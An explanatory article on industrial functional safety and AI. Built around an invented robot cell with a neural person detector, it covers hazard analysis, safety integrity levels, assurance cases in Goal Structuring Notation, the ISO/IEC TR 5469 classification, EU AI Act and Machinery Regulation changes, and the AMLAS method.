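# Assurance of AI and AI for assurance in industrial safety engineering

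## Safety assurance and the assurance case

Safety assurance is the work of justifying confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers do it for machines, chemical plants, railways, aircraft and cars, and document the result for people who did not design the system and may have to approve it. AI now enters this work both as part of the system that engineers must show to be safe and as a tool that helps them show it.

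A small factory example involves both assurance of AI and AI for assurance. The cell and its figures are invented. A robot arm moves metal parts from a conveyor to a press. The arm has no fence, because workers walk up to it several times an hour to clear jams. A camera covers the floor around it, and a neural network trained on pictures of people classifies each frame as "person" or "nobody". When the output is "person", the controller slows the arm. The network is a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. The cell's engineers also have to list the ways it could hurt someone, and they ask a language model (a model trained on text to generate text, code or structured documents) for a first draft.

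### Hazards, risk and safety functions

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for safety-related electrical and programmable equipment. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report on AI and functional safety, repeats the main definitions. Harm is physical injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the moving arm. A hazardous event is an event that may result in harm, such as the arm swinging at full speed while a worker leans in. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system can still carry some risk, and somebody has to decide how much is tolerable.

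A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. The cell has one that slows the arm within half a second when a person enters the zone. According to overview slides from the IEC (2022), hazard analysis determines what a safety function must do, and risk assessment determines how dependably it must do it. In the slides' example, a valve must open within two seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and this function must reduce the risk by a factor of 150.

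Under IEC 61508, good practice is to design the hazard away if possible before relying on safety functions. Guards and protective devices come next, and information for users comes last. For example, making a robot arm too weak to injure anyone would be better than adding any detector.

### How safety functions fail

Hardware can fail at random, as when a relay contact welds shut or a capacitor dries out. Nobody can predict when a given relay will fail, but records from thousands of relays give a usable failure rate. A systematic failure has a definite cause, and engineers can eliminate it only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documents.

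Software does not wear out, so its own failures are all systematic. A program with a wrong comparison gives the same wrong output whenever the same input and internal state recur. Replacing the computer does not help, and neither does running the same program on a second computer, because both fail together. The failures can still look random because nobody knows when the conditions that trigger them will next occur. The ILO Encyclopaedia of Occupational Health and Safety lists some of these conditions: a particular combination of inputs, an environmental factor, incomplete sensor readings, or an operator's typing error.

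Control-system faults often originate in the specification, before any code is written. The IEC slides summarise 34 control-system incidents studied by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of them, in design and implementation in 15%, and in changes after commissioning in 20%. The sample is small, so the individual percentages shouldn't carry much weight. But specification errors are hard to find by checking the program, because the program may match the faulty specification perfectly.

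When programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, some engineers doubted that software belonged in safety systems at all. Lundteigen (2026) recounts in *Functional Safety* that these sceptics preferred hardwired relays because software was less transparent, its faults could stay hidden for years, and it was too easy to change. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, grew out of the effort to find acceptable ways to use software despite these concerns.

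### Safety integrity levels

The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, which is the strictest. For a function that is called on at least once a year or runs continuously, each level sets a range for the rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the function unable to do its job when needed. A detector that slows the arm when the floor is empty has also failed, but the failure is not dangerous.

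| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit in ordinary terms |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | fewer than one in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | fewer than one in a million hours (about 114 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | fewer than one in 10 million hours (about 1,140 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | fewer than one in 100 million hours (about 11,400 years) |

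For functions that face less than one demand a year, the measure is the probability of failure per demand, which is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 at SIL 1 and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. Lundteigen gives the example of a tank that would exceed its design pressure once in five years without protection. If the owner tolerates this once in 10,000 years, protection must reduce the frequency 2,000-fold. A single safety function that provides all of this reduction may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which falls within SIL 3. The owner could instead combine a function that fails once in 100 demands with an independent device that fails once in 20.

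Suppose the risk assessment for the robot cell results in SIL 2. Because workers approach the arm many times a day, the hourly limit of one failure in a million hours applies. This limit covers the whole chain of camera, network, controller and brake, so the network gets only a share of it.

Lundteigen argues that levels are needed as well as numbers because the numbers do not account for every kind of failure and give engineers little guidance on how to build anything. Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails from records of other relays, but they have no comparable records for mistakes in a new specification. Each level therefore also sets requirements for how people work, which become stricter as the level rises. For example, static analysis (checking code automatically without running it) becomes highly recommended at SIL 3. It is reasonable to infer that careful work leaves fewer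 systematic faults, but meeting these requirements does not measure how many remain.

### Looking for hazards

A safety function can only address a hazardous event that somebody has thought of. Hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, has several established methods.

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) started in chemical plants. A group of specialists divides the plant into sections and, for each one, pairs properties such as pressure, flow or temperature with guidewords such as "more", "no", "reverse" or "late". Each pair suggests a deviation, and the group records its causes, consequences, existing safeguards, frequency and severity, along with any further action and who must take it. In Lundteigen's example, an outlet valve closes when it should not, the pressure in a gas separator rises too high, and the vessel may explode. HAZOP also works on data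 flows. For the cell, pairing "person signal" with "late" describes a signal that is delayed, perhaps because the processor is overloaded, so that the arm is still moving at full speed when the worker arrives.

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from control instead of deviations. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls what, and with which feedback. For each control action, they ask whether it would be unsafe if it were missing, occurred in the wrong circumstances, came too early, too late or out of order, stopped too soon or lasted too long. They then look for scenarios that would produce each unsafe case. In the cell, the "slow down" command might stop too soon because a worker crouches behind the conveyor and the network's output changes to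 "nobody". STPA is meant to find accidents like this, in which nothing has broken.

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is the car industry's method under the standard ISO 26262. Analysts define a hazardous event by combining a malfunction, such as unintended hard braking, with a driving situation, such as a busy motorway. They rate how severe the injuries could be, how often cars are in that situation, and how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm. Together, the three ratings give either an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or a finding that ordinary quality management is enough. Each hazardous event then gets a safety goal with the same level. Designers of robot cells similarly ask whether a worker could step clear.

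Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, caution that even the most effective methods can be imperfect and that using them takes skill, knowledge and experience.

### Claims, argument and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The argument is needed because hazard lists, test reports and calculations do not justify confidence by themselves.

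An assurance case breaks a claim down into narrower claims until a document or test result can support each one directly. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, writing for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, give the example of an electrical product. The product is safe if, among other things, its electrical hazard is under control. This requires an undamaged power cable, and the cable stays undamaged if its insulation is adequate. Some steps hold only under assumptions, such as that the user is experienced, and whoever writes the case is supposed to record them. Adler and Kläs recommend the format for technologies with too little of a track record in safety-critical use, which is why it comes up so often in discussions of AI.

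Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing such an argument. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out its rules. Rectangles hold claims, which are called "goals". Parallelograms hold "strategies", which explain how lower claims together support a higher one, and circles hold "solutions", which are references to evidence. Context has its own symbol, and ovals marked A or J hold assumptions and justifications. Solid arrowheads mark support and hollow ones mark context. Loops are not allowed, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly.

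Here is a fragment of the robot cell's case, with indentation in place of arrows:

- Goal G1: The robot cell is acceptably safe for people who enter the zone.
  - Context C1: Operating domain description (one indoor hall, fixed lighting, adult staff, no visitors)
  - Strategy S1: Argument over each hazardous event in the hazard analysis
    - Assumption A1: The hazard analysis covers every credible hazardous event.
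    - Goal G2: The risk of the arm striking a person at full speed is tolerable.
      - Goal G3: The detector misses people, or reports them later than 0.2 seconds, no more often than its share of the SIL 2 limit allows.
        - Solution Sn1: Detector test report
      - Goal G4: The controller slows the arm within 0.3 seconds of a report.
        - Solution Sn2: Controller timing measurements
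      - Goal G5: A person needs more than 0.5 seconds to walk from the zone's edge into the arm's reach.
        - Solution Sn3: Cell layout drawing

The operating domain in C1 is the set of conditions under which the engineers claim the cell is safe, and it applies to everything below G1. A full case would add a goal beside G2 for each of the other hazardous events, including a blow at slow speed.

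Some of these claims are easy to check. At a walking pace of 1.6 metres a second, a person covers 0.8 metres in half a second, so G5 can be checked by measuring a distance on a drawing. G3 is much harder to check, because by linking it to Sn1 the engineers assert that a test report is enough to establish a very low rate of misses, and testing alone can rarely demonstrate such rates. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that it would take around 115,000 years of failure-free operation to show that catastrophic failures in airliners occur only about once in a billion hours.

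A1 has a different weakness, which involves the language model. If the model's draft omits the possibility that the gripper throws a part when the arm brakes hard, and the engineers don't notice, no goal under S1 will deal with flying parts, but the diagram will look just as complete. SCSC acknowledges that GSN documents an argument that someone asserts, and that drawing the argument does not make it true. SCSC advises authors and reviewers to argue against a case as well as for it.

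### Writing a program and training a network

In conventional development, engineers derive requirements from hazards, then specify how each part must behave to meet those requirements, and then write the code. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the later checking into three tasks: checking that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements, that the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification, and that anything in the implementation that no requirement called for, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no unacceptable harm. At every step, engineers should be able to state a reason that others can check.

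The controller in the cell can go through this whole process. Its specification might require the arm's speed limit to drop when the "person" signal is on, and a reviewer can find the lines of code that lower the limit.

To train the detector, engineers collect images of the cell and have them labelled. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The engineers hope that a network that works on these examples will work on similar ones. They can still write the requirement "detect every person in the zone", but they have no specification of which patterns of pixels count as a person, which is why they use a network. Lundteigen describes the specification of an AI system as implicit in its training data. She gives this as one reason why the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, as she reads it, does not permit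 AI. She still treats that edition as current in July 2026.

Gaps in the data therefore cause the same kind of harm as gaps in a specification do elsewhere, and they are harder to see. If the images include hardly anyone kneeling, the network may miss a kneeling worker, and a reviewer looking for the fault would find only weights and images, with no faulty line of code. The Bureau of Indian Standards text adds that more observations of common cases can make the problem worse by steering the model away from rare but real ones.

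## Two ways AI enters safety engineering

A detector that misses a kneeling worker and a language model that leaves flying parts out of a hazard analysis can both get somebody hurt. The two errors cause harm in different ways, and engineers need different means to prevent them.

In assurance of AI, engineers must show that a system containing AI is safe. In AI for assurance, they use AI to help produce or judge the hazard analysis, tests, proofs or safety argument for a system, which may not contain any AI. The robot cell involves both, so its engineers need grounds for relying on the detector and separate grounds for relying on a hazard list that a language model drafted.

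### Following an error to harm

Suppose a worker kneels to free a jammed part and the network's output stays at "nobody". The arm continues at full speed because the controller gets no signal to slow it, and no human can intervene in the half second available. If the network classifies the next frames correctly, the episode is over, and it affected one machine at one moment. An engineer can later count such misses in the recordings and estimate how often they happen.

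The omission in the hazard analysis takes much longer to do damage. An engineer reads the draft, finds it reasonable and signs it, although it does not mention thrown parts. Nobody asks for a screen or a stronger gripper or tests for thrown parts, and the manufacturer ships forty cells without protection against them. The first part may be thrown two years later, long after the company stopped using that language model. Switching the model off would not help, because the error is now in the design and stays in every copy until someone finds it.

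If the detector makes a mistake, only another automatic device can act fast enough to stop the arm. But the draft goes through reviews, tests and commissioning before it affects the factory floor, so people have weeks or months to notice that something is missing, though they may not use that time well.

Errors can persist in both cases. All forty cells run the same weights, so a failure to detect kneeling workers is as systematic as an omission from a hazard list. But the controller acts on every output of the detector, while the drafting tool affects the plant only through what an engineer decides to do with the draft.

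### The classification in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. Clause 6 of ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged, gives engineers an example scheme for classifying uses of AI. A technical report of this kind imposes no requirements.

The report covers three uses:

- AI inside a safety function, such as the person detector.
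- Conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, such as a light curtain that stops an arm whose path a neural network plans. This aims at safe use of AI and needs no claim that the AI itself is safe.
- AI that helps engineers design and develop safety functions.

The first two uses require assurance of AI. The third overlaps with AI for assurance but also includes tools that write code. All three concern guards and protective devices. The report gives no method for AI that helps make a machine inherently safe or that writes the machine's user information.

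The scheme's usage levels describe where the AI is used and what it can decide. The right-hand column applies them to the robot cell.

| Usage level | Position and role of the AI | Possible example in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety-related system and can make the function's decisions automatically | The person detector |
| A2 | Runs in the safety-related system but cannot make those decisions, for instance because it only does diagnosis | A model that estimates brake wear |
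| B1 | Serves only during development; automated decision-making of the resulting function is possible | A model that writes the controller's code |
| B2 | Serves only during development; no automated decision-making of the function is possible | A model that drafts the hazard analysis |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A scheduler whose choices change how often parts jam |
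| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, thanks to segregation and control of its behaviour | A parts counter on a separate computer |

A technology class describes how far engineers can justify the AI with existing methods. They can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. Those standards only partly cover Class II technology, but engineers can identify further requirements and methods to cover the rest. For Class III technology, the existing standards are not enough, and engineers cannot identify requirements and methods that would fill the gap. One component may span several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that do a network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the deep-learning model that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III.

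Levels and classes combine as follows.

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Risk-reduction concepts of existing standards apply | An "appropriate set of requirements" for each level: existing concepts plus AI-specific considerations | No adequate properties and methods known in 2024 |
| D | Risk-reduction concepts of existing standards apply | Same as Class I | Same as Class I |

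According to a footnote, learning must end before the AI goes into service at every level except D. A detector used at level A1 would fall outside the scheme if it kept adjusting its weights using new data from the factory.

The cell's detector cannot be Class I, because nobody can specify which patterns of pixels make up a person. It belongs in Class II if the engineers can find methods good enough for that class, and in Class III otherwise. The table lists no way to keep a Class III detector in the safety function, so the engineers would have to protect workers with a fence or a light curtain and use the detector for something else.

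The line between Class II and Class III is hard to draw because Class II requires methods that achieve "the necessary risk reduction", which depends on the safety function. The same network might then be Class II in a SIL 1 function and Class III in a SIL 3 function, but the table does not include SILs. The Class II entry also has the same wording for five usage levels, from a detector that controls an arm to a tool used only in the office, so engineers have to work out the requirements for each level from the later clauses on risk factors, verification, architecture and process.

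The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, described much the same gap in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). The methods behind AI algorithms differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that developers need alternative safety arguments, and there are no generally agreed norms for good practice yet. British enforcing authorities accept an argument from first principles where no standard fits, and the guidance recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe. Much of the work therefore remains after a Class II finding, because somebody still has to build the safety argument and persuade an assessor.

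### Hard cases

A model that estimates brake wear from motor current and advises a technician when to replace the pads would fall under assurance of AI. It runs throughout the cell's life, and each wrong output concerns one brake on one day. This is true even though a person makes the decision, as with the hazard analysis.

If the safety calculation relies on the model's advice, the model needs assurance like any other part of the system, even though it never controls the brake. Suppose the brake fails dangerously once in a million hours, and the engineers assume that the model catches 90% of developing faults in time for a repair. The calculated rate is then one dangerous failure in ten million hours. If the model catches only 60%, the actual rate is four in ten million hours. A use of AI therefore does not count as AI for assurance just because a person makes a decision between the model's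 output and the brake.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text classifies diagnostic functions as A2. A note adds that the evaluation can change if the diagnosis is critical to functional safety rather than a minor contributor, but the text does not explain how. It is also unclear where a wear model belongs if it runs on the maintenance department's server, outside the safety-related system. The model would no longer fit the wording of A2, and C would suggest only an indirect influence.

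**A language model that writes the safety controller's code.** The model never runs in the cell, so its errors reach the cell through its output, as the drafting tool's do, although writing code is not itself assurance. A wrong comparison in the code is an ordinary systematic fault, present in every copy. Engineers can look for it with the specification, reviews and tests they would use on a colleague's code, without a theory of learned components. They do need to know how much checking the output requires, which is the subject of tool qualification. If the same model also writes the tests, it may repeat a misreading of the specification in both the code and the tests, and the tests will pass.

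The scheme's distinction between B1 and B2 is ambiguous. The levels differ in whether "automated decision-making of the function" is possible, which could refer to the finished function or to its development. If it refers to the finished function, the model would be at B1, because the controller slows the arm without human approval. If it refers to development, B1 means the model's output goes into the product unreviewed and B2 means an engineer decides, so code that an engineer has reviewed would be at B2. This matters because each level is supposed to get its own set of requirements.

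A related problem arises when a language model drafts a hazard analysis. If the model is Class III technology, the table lists no adequate methods, even if an experienced team independently redoes the whole analysis. The scheme leaves open whether the team's work counts as a complementary method and so moves the model up to Class II.

A guard is a separate function that checks or limits a learned component while it runs. Suppose the engineers add a second network that stops the arm when it detects an unfamiliar image. This arrangement doesn't fall under the report's second use, which requires the protective function to be conventional. The second network is part of a safety function and can act by itself, so it is another A1 component and needs its own assurance.

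An error in the guard does harm only when the detector errs as well, so the pair's failure rate depends on how often both fail together. If the detector misses one person in 100 and the guard overlooks one dangerous situation in 100, the pair fails one time in 10,000 if the failures are independent. But if both networks learned from images with hardly anyone kneeling, they may fail together. If the guard overlooks half of the detector's misses, the pair fails one time in 200, only half as often as the detector alone. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), slides on a late draft of the technical report, lists redundant learned components as the option for cases where engineers have neither a conventional back-up nor safe limits to impose.

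**A model that changes how often a safety function is called on.** In Lundteigen's tank example, a safety function that faces one demand in five years and fails once in 2,000 demands keeps the dangerous event to the tolerated once in 10,000 years. Now the owner installs an AI controller that runs the process closer to its limits to get more product, and the pressure climbs too high twice a year. Nobody has touched the safety function. The dangerous event nevertheless becomes ten times as frequent:

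2 demands per year × 1/2,000 failures per demand = 1/1,000 per year

To get back to the tolerated frequency, the protection would have to fail no more than once in 20,000 demands. Demands on the function also now exceed one a year, so engineers must grade it by its hourly failure rate.

This is assurance of AI, but the claim that needs support is about the demand rate rather than the correctness of individual outputs. The engineers can limit how the controller can change the pressure, or design the protection for the worst demand rate the controller could cause.

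The technical report's example for level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate. But according to a note, that level includes techniques that clearly provide additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. A controller that multiplies the demands by ten hardly fits that description. Under the note, a Class III system that gives workers spoken warnings on top of complete conventional protection would fall in the part of the table with no adequate methods, even though its failure is assumed not to be critical. Engineers would do better to decide separately whether an indirect influence can make things worse and by how much.

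### The specification in preparation

The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI and IEC's functional-safety committee are writing a technical specification on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 22440, through a joint working group. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 application examples.

The three uses remain much the same in the scope that BSI, the British standards body, published for Part 3. However, the third now covers AI that helps engineers "design, develop and verify" safety functions, where the 2024 report has only design and development. This adds AI that writes tests or checks proofs. Neither version mentions hazard analysis or the review of a safety case by name. The scope also includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

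None of the three parts of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is listed as a published specification. Part 3 is a committee draft, which national standards bodies vote and comment on before the working group revises it. The comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The catalogue entries for Parts 1 and 2 show only that the committee registered both as new projects on 6 May 2024. Such entries can lag well behind a committee's work, so both parts may have advanced since then. The German standards body DIN has had its own project for Part 1 since February 2025.

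### Safety components in EU law

EU law classifies AI by its purpose and by the consequences of its failure. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI, and one way for AI to be high-risk is to be a safety component of a regulated product that needs third-party conformity assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act with effect from 27 July 2026 and rewrote the definition. A safety component is now a component of a product or AI system that meets either of two conditions:

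- its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property, or
- its failure or malfunction puts people or property in danger.

AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, convenience, quality control and similar functions does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The cell's detector qualifies as a safety component because of its purpose. The second condition covers more AI than many developers may expect. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Even if the provider describes it purely in terms of efficiency, it is a safety component because its failure could produce carbon monoxide or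 cause a fire or explosion. At least some AI that TR 5469 would place at level C, as only indirectly relevant to safety, is therefore a safety component in EU law. The Commission also considers that a manufacturer cannot avoid the high-risk class by choosing to assess its own product using harmonised standards.

### Machinery after the 2026 amendments

How the AI Act applies to a high-risk system depends on the product. Annex I of the act lists product laws in two sections. For products covered by Section A, such as toys and medical devices, the act's high-risk duties apply directly. For those covered by Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that most of the act does not apply directly and the sector's own legislation has to incorporate the AI requirements.

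The 2026 amendments moved the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) from Section A to Section B as a compromise. According to Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, the European Parliament had wanted to exempt regulated products in general from the AI Act, arguing that they already had plenty of rules, and the dispute nearly derailed the negotiations.

So the robot cell's detector can still be high-risk, but the AI Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, technical documentation, cybersecurity, quality management and post-sale monitoring.

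According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reprints the machinery amendments, until machinery standards for high-risk AI exist, AI that complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for such AI. This doesn't help manufacturers much yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, reports one harmonised standard under the AI Act, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The European standards bodies missed deadlines for the whole set in April and August 2025.

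These dates are now in force:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties begin for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, which include critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties begin for high-risk AI in Section A products; the machinery requirements for high-risk AI must apply by this date |

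A cell placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 must comply with the old directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). One placed on the market in March 2027, for example, comes under the new regulation, possibly more than a year before the AI requirements apply.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, published by Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation objects to this gap. It describes a forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a person, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. It argues that the current Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act, and that standards cannot create protections missing from the law.

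The complaint about timing seems fair, but EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, points out that the Machinery Regulation already addresses software, autonomous systems and AI. Part A of the regulation's Annex I, for example, requires third-party assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This may not help with the cell, because a detector whose weights the manufacturer freezes before delivery does not obviously evolve. TR 5469 calls for such frozen weights at level A1.

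The confederation also worries that a future, narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The current definition covers the forklift's brake under both conditions.

### Engineering tools in EU law

The language model that drafts the hazard analysis is probably not a safety component, because it is not a component of the cell. The same applies to a model that writes the controller's code on an engineer's computer. One new paragraph of the AI Act is worded more broadly, classing "AI systems" whose failure would endanger health and safety as safety components without repeating that they must be part of a product. Read alone, this could include a drafting tool whose omission leads to an injury. The narrower reading is more plausible, however, because the definition refers to a component and the paragraph is evidently meant to limit the exclusion for convenience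 and optimisation.

Tool suppliers may still have a duty when the product itself contains high-risk AI. Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk AI system and a third party whose AI models, tools or services are "used or integrated in" that system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt, apart from general-purpose AI models. The rule might cover a service that labelled a detector's training images, but a language model that drafted the hazard list fits the wording less well.

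Article 25 is not among the provisions that still apply to machinery such as robot cells, and the Commission's delegated acts do not have to reflect it. For now, a robot-cell manufacturer that wants the supplier to disclose a drafting tool's known weaknesses, or to report changes to the model, will have to require this in the contract.

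## What an assurance case must claim about a learned component

In the robot cell's safety case, goal G3 limits how often the detector may miss a person, and its only evidence is one test report. A careful reviewer would ask who decided what counts as a person, where the limit came from, whether the test images resemble the factory floor, and whether the detector will still work after two years of exposure to oil mist. The case needs a claim, supported by evidence, to answer each question.

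### Requirements without a specification

If engineers try to define "person" in terms of pixels, any rule precise enough to program will be wrong about some people. A rule about height fails when a worker kneels, a rule about skin colour fails when he wears gloves and a hood, and a rule about movement fails when he stands still.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and what its explicit requirements capture. They say the gap arises because machines take over perception and decisions from accountable humans. A supervisor watching the arm would recognise a person at once, and nobody would ask him to define one. Leaving the requirement implicit in the training data works badly for accidents, because the data contain few examples of rare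 events and engineers must still show that the system controls them.

Engineers state the requirement for a learned component indirectly. They limit how often it may be wrong, describe the operating domain in which that limit applies, and set conditions on the data. These are imperfect substitutes for a specification. For a detector of people, a miss rate does not identify which people it misses, and the data include only people who were photographed.

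The instructions for labelling the images probably come closest to a definition. Labellers may disagree, for example, about whether a frame that shows only a gloved hand at its edge is "person" or "nobody". If they do, the network learns the inconsistency, and a test set labelled in the same way may not reveal the problem. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for retinal scans that made 30% fewer errors when its developers used labels that three specialists had agreed on after resolving their differences, instead of a majority vote by the same three.

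*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that a conventional safety case depends on showing that the system behaves as specified and that engineers have analysed all the hazards, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do after training it. The paper mostly covers generative models, which suppliers may change without notice. The cell's detector avoids that problem because its weights are frozen, but its engineers still have to test it to learn what it can do.

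### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. It mainly addresses models that learn from labelled examples before they go into service, such as the detector. Each of its six stages produces part of the argument, written in Goal Structuring Notation.

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies the safety requirements that the system's designers assigned to it, in the stated environment | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component |
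| 2. Safety requirements | The measurable requirements on the model preserve the intent of the assigned ones | Expert review, or simulation of a system that obeys them |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough for building and judging the model | Justification of the data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data, and validation results |
| 4. Learning | The team developed the model in an adequate way | A log of design decisions, and results on internal test data |
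| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on inputs that played no part in its development | Independent tests, mathematical proofs or both |
| 6. Deployment | The component still satisfies its requirements inside the system and throughout operation | Integration tests in realistic scenarios, a log of predicted errors, and monitoring |

The stages form a loop. If verification shows that the model fails in some conditions, the team may have to collect more data or reconsider the requirements.

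Scoping for the robot cell starts from a hazardous event, the arm striking a person at full speed. The resulting requirement is that the detector must report anyone who enters the zone within 0.2 seconds. At this stage the requirement includes no accuracy figure and nothing specific to neural networks, so a light curtain would have to meet it too.

The second stage makes the requirement measurable. Suppose the detector may use half of the SIL 2 limit, and workers enter the zone five times an hour:

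5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour ÷ 5 entries per hour = 10⁻⁷ misses per entry

The detector is allowed to miss one entry in ten million. Developers of image networks usually measure misses per frame instead, and converting between per-frame and per-entry rates is error-prone. At 50 frames a second, the detector has ten frames in which to report the worker. If it missed 3% of frames and the misses were independent, it would miss all ten about six times in 10¹⁶ entries. But if it does not recognise kneeling people, it will probably miss a kneeling worker in all ten frames. Engineers can therefore infer little about safety from a per-frame miss rate until they know how the misses cluster.

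AMLAS also calls for robustness requirements, which cover inputs that are similar but not identical to the training data. The cell's detector should find people in any posture or clothing and under every lighting condition in the hall, even when the conveyor partly hides them or the lens is slightly dirty.

From these, the engineers derive four kinds of data requirement:

- Relevance: the images come from a camera at the height and angle used in the cell.
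- Completeness: they show people standing, bending, kneeling and lying in every part of the zone, under each lighting condition and with different parts of the body hidden.
- Balance: kneeling and lying people appear often enough for training and testing, even if they are rare on the factory floor.
- Accuracy: labellers mark a frame "person" if any part of a body is in the zone, including a gloved hand.

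The team then assembles three separate datasets. Developers train the network on the first and compare candidate networks on the second. Other people collect the third, the verification data, to find realistic ways to make the detector fail, and the developers never see it. If the developers knew that the detector had missed a worker carrying a sheet of metal, they could train it on that image and fix that one failure without correcting the underlying weakness.

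During the learning stage, the developers record why they chose this type of network and how they set its threshold, the score above which it outputs "person". A lower threshold gives fewer misses but more needless slowdowns. Setting it trades a worker's safety against production, so safety engineers should take part in the decision, even though it looks like routine tuning.

After independent verification, the team installs the detector and plans for its expected errors. Hawkins and colleagues point out that pedestrians do not vanish, so a system can ignore a brief gap in detecting someone it has already found. The cell's controller could similarly keep the arm slow after any detection until the worker leaves and presses a button outside the zone. That would protect a worker who walks in upright and then kneels, even if the network cannot recognise kneeling people.

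### Four premises and their weak points

Without the diagrams, the argument for the detector comes down to four premises:

1. The requirement is adequate: if the detector meets it, the risk of the arm striking someone is tolerable.
2. The data represent the people and conditions in the operating domain.
3. The trained model meets the requirement.
4. Deployment preserves this performance in the installed cell for as long as the cell is in service.

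It follows that the detector's contribution to the risk is tolerable within the operating domain. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

AMLAS assumes part of premise 1, that the system's designers assigned the right safety requirements to the component, and leaves the support for this to the safety case of the whole system. If the hazard analysis overlooked a worker reaching in from behind the press, where the camera cannot see him, the detector could pass every later stage and he could still lose a hand. Another difficulty is that accuracy does not measure harm. As Hawkins and colleagues note, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph, though both count as one error.

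The best approach is to derive the limit from a tolerable risk, as in the calculation above, or from the performance of an existing system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a satellite network for detecting wildfires, whose permitted rate of false alerts is derived from a current alert service's average of 52 a month. AMLAS also requires the team to analyse the model's errors and report them to whoever does the hazard analysis. These measures make the premise defensible, provided the hazard analysis is sound.

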